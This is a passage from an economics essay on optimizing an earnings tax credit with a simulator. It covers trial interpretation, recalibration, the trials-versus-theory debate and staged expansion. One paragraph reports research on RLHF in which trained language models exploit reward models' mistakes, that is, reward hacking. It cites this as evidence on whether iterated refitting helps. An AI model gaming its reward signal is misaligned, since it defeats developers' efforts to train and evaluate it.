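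The percentages are judgments based on little evidence. For delivery, the team can use claiming rates from similar credits. For market feedback, it has a simple supply-and-demand model in which feedback shrinks the gain, a Canadian model in which feedback reversed it, and evidence of favourable spillovers in Kenya. A range from −50 to 100 percent would be easy to defend. If different values within the defensible range favour different rules, the team should tell the government, because a single best guess would hide that.

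The team can also discount untested gains during the search. An optimizer that counts only a quarter of each such gain would rank Rule A above Rule B from the start. It would still favour rules that the simulator overrates, but it would be less likely to give up a dollar of direct response for two dollars of simulated feedback.

### What different trial results imply

Most trials will give a less tidy result than a clean pass. The next step depends on which forecast failed:

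| Trial result | What it implies | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The direct response matches the forecast, and outside evidence puts the real share above break-even | Rule B is probably the better rule | Expand Rule B in stages |
| The direct response matches, but the evidence puts the share below break-even | Rule B passed and is probably the wrong choice | Expand Rule A, and test Rule B's market feedback in a few whole areas |
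| The response is too small, although people knew about the credit and received it | The simulator overstates how strongly people react | Recalibrate, search again and run a new trial |
| The response is too small, and few people claimed | Delivery failed, and the trial says little about how people react | Fix the delivery and repeat the trial, leaving the behavioural assumptions alone |
| The response is larger than forecast | The simulator is wrong in a fortunate direction, and its ranking of other rules is also in doubt | Recalibrate before expanding |
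| Welfare matches, but employment and hours both miss | Two errors cancelled out | Treat it as a failed forecast |
| The confidence interval contains both zero and the forecast | The trial was too small | Enlarge it, or choose the cheaper or simpler rule |
| Participants end up clearly worse off | Rule B does harm before any market feedback | Stop |

If people respond to a credit more than forecast, the optimizer will have set other parts of the rule wrongly too, such as making the withdrawal rate too high. Rule B may still be a good policy in that case, but a better one is probably available, so a team shouldn't treat the larger response as a simple pass.

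### Recalibrating after a failed forecast

Todd and Wolpin note that researchers can use the same trial twice, first for a held-out test and then to refit the model to both groups, which makes its estimates more precise. After the refit, a close match to that trial is no longer evidence that the model is right.

Recalibration goes wrong when the team changes a convenient parameter instead of the faulty one. Suppose Rule B raises employment by 2 points instead of the forecast 4. Everyone may have understood the credit but responded half as strongly as forecast, or only half of the participants may have understood it and responded as forecast. The team can make the simulator reproduce the 2 points either way, but an optimizer would recommend different policies in the two cases. If only half understood the credit, a campaign that raised understanding from 50 to 80 percent would increase the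 effect to 3.2 points. The same campaign would achieve nothing if everyone already understood the credit. The team can find out which explanation is right from the survey question about whether people understood the credit, which costs very little to include.

The new parameters should also fit earlier trials. If a parameter change reproduces the new result but makes the simulator much worse at reproducing the results of Paycheck Plus, something else probably caused the new result.

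Correcting the direct response will usually change the simulated market feedback too, even though the trial didn't test it, because wages and tax receipts move less if fewer people take jobs. Suppose Rule B's direct response turns out to be $100 instead of $200, and its simulated market feedback also halves, from $250 to $125. Rule B's total then falls to $375, below Rule A's $400, although the trial measured a shortfall of only $100.

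After recalibration, the optimizer may choose a rule that nobody has tried. The team can't test it on the old participants, because it used their data to choose the rule. The new rule needs its own registered forecast and new participants.

### Why repeated rounds may not help

Repeating this cycle could arguably lead to a worse rule, although it looks like a safe way to improve a policy. In each round, the team runs a trial, corrects the simulator and searches for a better rule to test next. The trials remove errors in the simulator's estimate of the direct response, so the search can no longer select a rule because of those errors. It can still select a rule because the simulator overrates its effects through market feedback or anticipation, and it will increasingly favour such rules.

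Add a Rule C to the example, and suppose that a quarter of every rule's untested part is real. At first the simulator greatly overrates the direct response to Rule C:

| Rule | First simulated gain | Simulated gain after recalibration | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $300 + $100 = $400 | $300 + $100 = $400 | $325 |
| B | $200 + $400 = $600 | $200 + $400 = $600 | $300 |
| C | $500 + $200 = $700 | $300 + $200 = $500 | $350 |

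The optimizer picks Rule C, and the trial finds a direct response of $300 instead of $500. The team corrects the simulator and searches again. Rule B now ranks first and passes its trial. Every step looks like good practice, but the government has adopted the worst of the three rules after rejecting the best.

Repeated rounds of trials can do damage, but they don't always. Suppose an optimizer ranks 100 rules whose true gains have a standard deviation of $100. Suppose the simulator's errors in the direct response and in the untested part each have the same standard deviation, and that all three quantities are independent and normally distributed. On average, the top-ranked rule is truly $145 better than the typical rule, and each kind of error inflates its score by another $145. If trials then remove every error in the direct response, the new winner's true advantage rises to $177, and so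 does the inflation from errors in the untested part. Repeated rounds do damage when the rules with the most overrated untested parts also tend to be worse in reality. That is plausible when an optimizer gives up direct response to gain simulated feedback, but it isn't necessarily true of every simulator.

The closest evidence comes from outside economics. Chemical engineers often fit a model to a plant's latest output, use it to choose new settings, run the plant and fit the model again. According to *Real-Time Optimization Meets Bayesian Optimization and Derivative-Free Optimization* (2020), this loop reliably reaches the best settings only if some parameter values give the model the same optimum as the plant. A model with the wrong structure may have no such values.

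Mandur and Budman (2015), in *Simultaneous model identification and optimization in presence of model-plant mismatch*, simulated a penicillin plant and gave the optimizer a model that left out the gradual breakdown of penicillin in water. After each batch, the procedure adjusted two other parameters to fit the data. It settled on a starting sugar concentration of about 34 grams per litre, which produced 445 grams of penicillin. That was about 25 percent less than the 592 grams it would have produced at the best concentration, about 55 grams per litre. The procedure stopped there because, at higher concentrations, the parameters had to change so much to make up for the missing process that the model no longer predicted that more sugar would help.

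Mandur and Budman solved this by also making the model match how the output changes with each setting. Their corrected loop reached the true optimum. *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (2021) describes another method, which leaves the model unchanged and uses measurements from the plant to correct the optimization problem directly. The difficult step is estimating how the real plant responds to small changes in the settings.

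For Rule B, trial arms with different credit sizes and withdrawal rates provide that information about the direct response but not about market feedback. The engineers could weigh all the penicillin at the end of each batch, while a small trial doesn't measure most of Rule B's $600. The penicillin study therefore shows that a loop can get stuck even with better measurements than a policy team will have, but it doesn't show that each round makes the policy worse.

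Language model training offers evidence on the other side. Developers often train a model to score well with a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. The trained model tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so developers collect new preferences, retrain the reward model and repeat. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four such rounds with small models, using a much larger reward model in place of human judges. The gap between the predicted and true scores shrank with each round. Improvements levelled off after about three rounds, and some exploitation remained after the fourth.

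Repetition helped, but the stand-in for human judges scored complete answers, so each round could reveal any mistake that the trained model had exploited. Small trials never reveal mistakes about market feedback, however many the team runs. Neither study settles the question for economic policy, but the difference between them suggests that the most important factor is how much of the outcome each round can measure.

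Wolf and colleagues' results also suggest two precautions. The best method retrained the reward model on data from every round, so a policy team should fit its simulator to all its trials. Restarting from the original language model each round was also the most reliable approach, because a model trained onward from the latest version couldn't recover from exploitation in earlier rounds. A policy team can restart each search from current policy or a simple credit, so that features of the last optimized rule are less likely to survive only because nobody reexamined them.

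### The dispute over trials and theory

Economists have disagreed for decades about how much can be learned from a trial without a theory. *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (Deaton and Cartwright, 2018) argues that trials produce useful predictions only as part of a wider programme that finds out "why things work". In one of its examples, a new way of using fertilizer raises the yields and incomes of the cocoa farmers in a trial. If every cocoa farmer adopts it, the price of cocoa falls, and because buyers don't want much more cocoa at the lower price, farmers' incomes fall too. The trial result is correct, but it is useful only as one number in a model of the cocoa market.

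They also doubt that repeating a trial solves the problem, and cite a story from the philosopher Bertrand Russell. A chicken learns over many mornings that the farmer's arrival means food, but on Christmas morning he wrings her neck. A randomized trial on all the earlier mornings would have supported her conclusion. Ten small, temporary trials of Rule B would have the same weakness, because they could confirm the $200 ten times without testing the $400.

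In *Randomization and Social Policy Evaluation Revisited*, Heckman (2020) writes that the planners of the American income trials wanted to estimate how people respond to income and tax rates, so that economists could simulate many untried policies. As the trials went on, their administrators settled for measuring the effects of the particular plans they had tested. Heckman thinks that later trials improved the statistics but still often answer small questions of little use to policy. He adds that randomization itself assumes that holding a lottery doesn't change the programme or who takes part in it.

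Supporters of trials reply that theory is often a poor guide. *The Experimental Approach to Development Economics* (Banerjee and Duflo, 2009) compares two programmes that raised school attendance in poor countries. Treating children for intestinal worms cost $3.25 for each extra year of schooling, while hiring an extra teacher cost about $60. No economic theory would have predicted such a large gap, and the charities that ran such programmes didn't know about it either. The charity that paid for the worm treatment was also enthusiastic about free school uniforms, which turned out to cost $100 for each extra year.

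Banerjee and Duflo also describe how later trials can correct earlier ones. After the Indian camera scheme cut teachers' absences, Seva Mandir, the charity that ran the schools, kept the cameras where they were and tried other ideas before expanding the scheme. One was a diary in which pupils wrote every school day, so that parents could see when the teacher had been away. The diaries had no effect on teachers' attendance, but test scores rose. Nobody had predicted the rise, so it could have been due to chance. Seva Mandir then put cameras in all its schools and ran a new trial of the diaries to check the result.

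The two sides agree on more than the tone of the dispute suggests. Banerjee and Duflo accept that applying a trial's result elsewhere requires assumptions, and they write that equilibrium effects, their term for market feedback, pose a problem with "no perfect solution". They regard these effects as the one clear reason to prefer large studies to small ones. Deaton and Cartwright want to combine trials with models.

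Both sides' warnings are more serious when the rule has been optimized. Most of Rule B's gain depends on things that only theory or a much larger trial can address, as Deaton and Cartwright would expect. But the theory here is the simulator, and the optimizer chose Rule B because it scored so highly there. Banerjee (2019), in his Nobel lecture, calls economists' models "toy universes" and gives an example that matters for an earnings credit. The standard model of work assumes that the psychological burden of an hour's work doesn't depend on how much the worker earns or how well off the worker feels. If that assumption is wrong, further optimization within the simulator won't reveal the error.

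Theory is most useful when it helps a team decide what to check in the data. Attanasio and Blair describe a case from PROGRESA. Some people feared that shopkeepers would take part of the cash by raising prices, but average food prices were about the same in treated and control villages. Orazio Attanasio and Elena Pastorino then built a model of shops that give discounts on larger quantities. It predicted that the cash would increase those discounts, and the trial data matched the prediction. Prices had risen for people who bought small amounts of basic foods and fallen for people who bought large amounts, a change that the comparison of averages had missed.

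Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, proposes a compromise based on a 1953 paper by the economist Jacob Marschak. Researchers often don't need every parameter of a model to answer a particular policy question. They may need only some combination of the parameters, which is easier to estimate and depends on fewer assumptions. Heckman admits that full models of how taxes affect work have sometimes produced absurd estimates.

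The same principle applies to the break-even share. The team can choose between Rules A and B without an accurate forecast of wages, prices and taxes, as long as it knows whether the real share is above or below one third. A trial in a moderate number of areas might be enough to determine that.

### The objection that discounting rejects good policies

Some policies work mostly through channels that small trials miss. For example, a government that counted only what such a trial can measure would have badly underrated India's employment reform. If governments were this cautious about every policy, they would favour modest rules with quick, visible effects over rules that improve a whole market.

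This is a good reason to give untested gains some weight, and the break-even calculation does. If the evidence suggests that half of Rule B's untested gain is real, the government should prefer Rule B, even though most of its simulated gain is untested. The objection is also weaker for a rule that an optimizer chose. The Indian government hadn't used a simulator to search thousands of reforms for the one with the largest predicted market feedback.

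The better answer is that a government can often find out before it commits the whole country. Suppose it thinks that the real share is equally likely to be 80 percent or −20 percent:

| | Rule A | Rule B | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the untested part is real | $380 | $520 | $520 |
| The untested channels do harm worth 20% of the predicted gain | $280 | $120 | $280 |
| Average | $330 | $320 | $400 |

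If the government has to choose now, it should pick Rule A, which is slightly better on average. If it could learn the true share first, its average gain would be $400 per adult a year, $70 more than with Rule A. Suppose it adopts Rule A for three years, learns the true share from areas that try Rule B, and then uses the better rule for 17 years. The average gain over the 20 years is $7,790 per adult, compared with $6,600 from keeping Rule A and $6,400 from adopting Rule B at once.

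No real study gives a perfect answer, so the true value of waiting is lower, and the government also has to subtract the cost of the study. If Rule B is good, everyone outside the test areas goes without an extra $140 a year while the government waits. The government should move faster when a policy prevents serious harm, or when the break-even share is far below anything the evidence suggests.

### Expanding in stages

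A staged expansion is the practical way to learn the real share. Banerjee and Duflo complain that researchers have made too little effort to test programmes at medium scale after small successes, which is when problems of delivery would show up. Medium scale is also where market feedback starts to appear. In a country with 200 local labour markets, the stages for Rule B might look like this:

| Stage | Areas with the credit | What the team can newly check |
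|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Claims, errors and delays under a normal workload |
| 2 | 40 | Wages and jobs across whole areas, including for people who can't claim |
| 3 | 100 | Smaller market effects, and tricks that accountants and software firms start to sell |
| 4 | 200 | National trends only, because no comparison areas remain |

A lottery should decide which areas go first. If areas volunteer, the early ones will probably be those where the credit works best, as happened with Opower's energy letters. Choosing the order at random also turns each of the first three stages into a trial. In stage 2, 40 areas with the credit and 160 without it give about the same precision as 64 in each group. If the team has employment records for everyone, and past employment explains most of the differences between areas, this is about enough to detect a rise of 2.4 points in total employment. Rule B would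 produce that rise if the elasticity of labour demand were 1.

People in the waiting areas may change their behaviour because they know the credit is coming. Banerjee and Duflo note that critics raised this problem with PROGRESA, whose control villages knew the programme would reach them eventually. If people put off taking a job until the credit starts, employment in the waiting areas falls and Rule B looks better than it is. The government can reduce the problem by announcing each area's start date only shortly beforehand, although this leaves local offices less time to prepare.

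Before the first stage, the government should publish the results that would stop the expansion. It might stop if total employment in the treated areas falls below that in the waiting areas, if wages fall by more than 2 percent for workers who can't claim the credit, or if the credit costs 15 percent more than forecast. Each limit needs a statistical margin, because repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. With four independent checks, a 1.3 percent chance of a false alarm at each one keeps the overall chance at about 5 percent. But requiring stronger evidence to stop can let a harmful policy spread further, so the government may reasonably accept more false alarms for the most serious harms.

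The law should pause the expansion automatically when it reaches a limit, unless the legislature votes to continue. By stage 3, half the country's areas will have the credit, and few politicians will want to take it away because of a statistical report.

Stopping also costs money. People will have taken jobs, moved or signed leases because of the credit, and ending it overnight would punish them for trusting the government. If the expansion stops at stage 2, when 500,000 people receive an average of $1,200 a year, paying them for another two years would cost $1.2 billion. The government should budget for that sum from the start, multiplied by its estimate of the chance that it will have to stop.

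A clear plan for reversing the policy can make the expansion less useful as a test. If people know that the government may end the credit, they will treat it as temporary, and the expansion will provide little evidence of how they would act if they expected the credit to last. The government can avoid this problem in a few areas by guaranteeing the credit to current recipients for ten years, whatever happens to the policy. For 50,000 people, the guarantee would cost up to $600 million.
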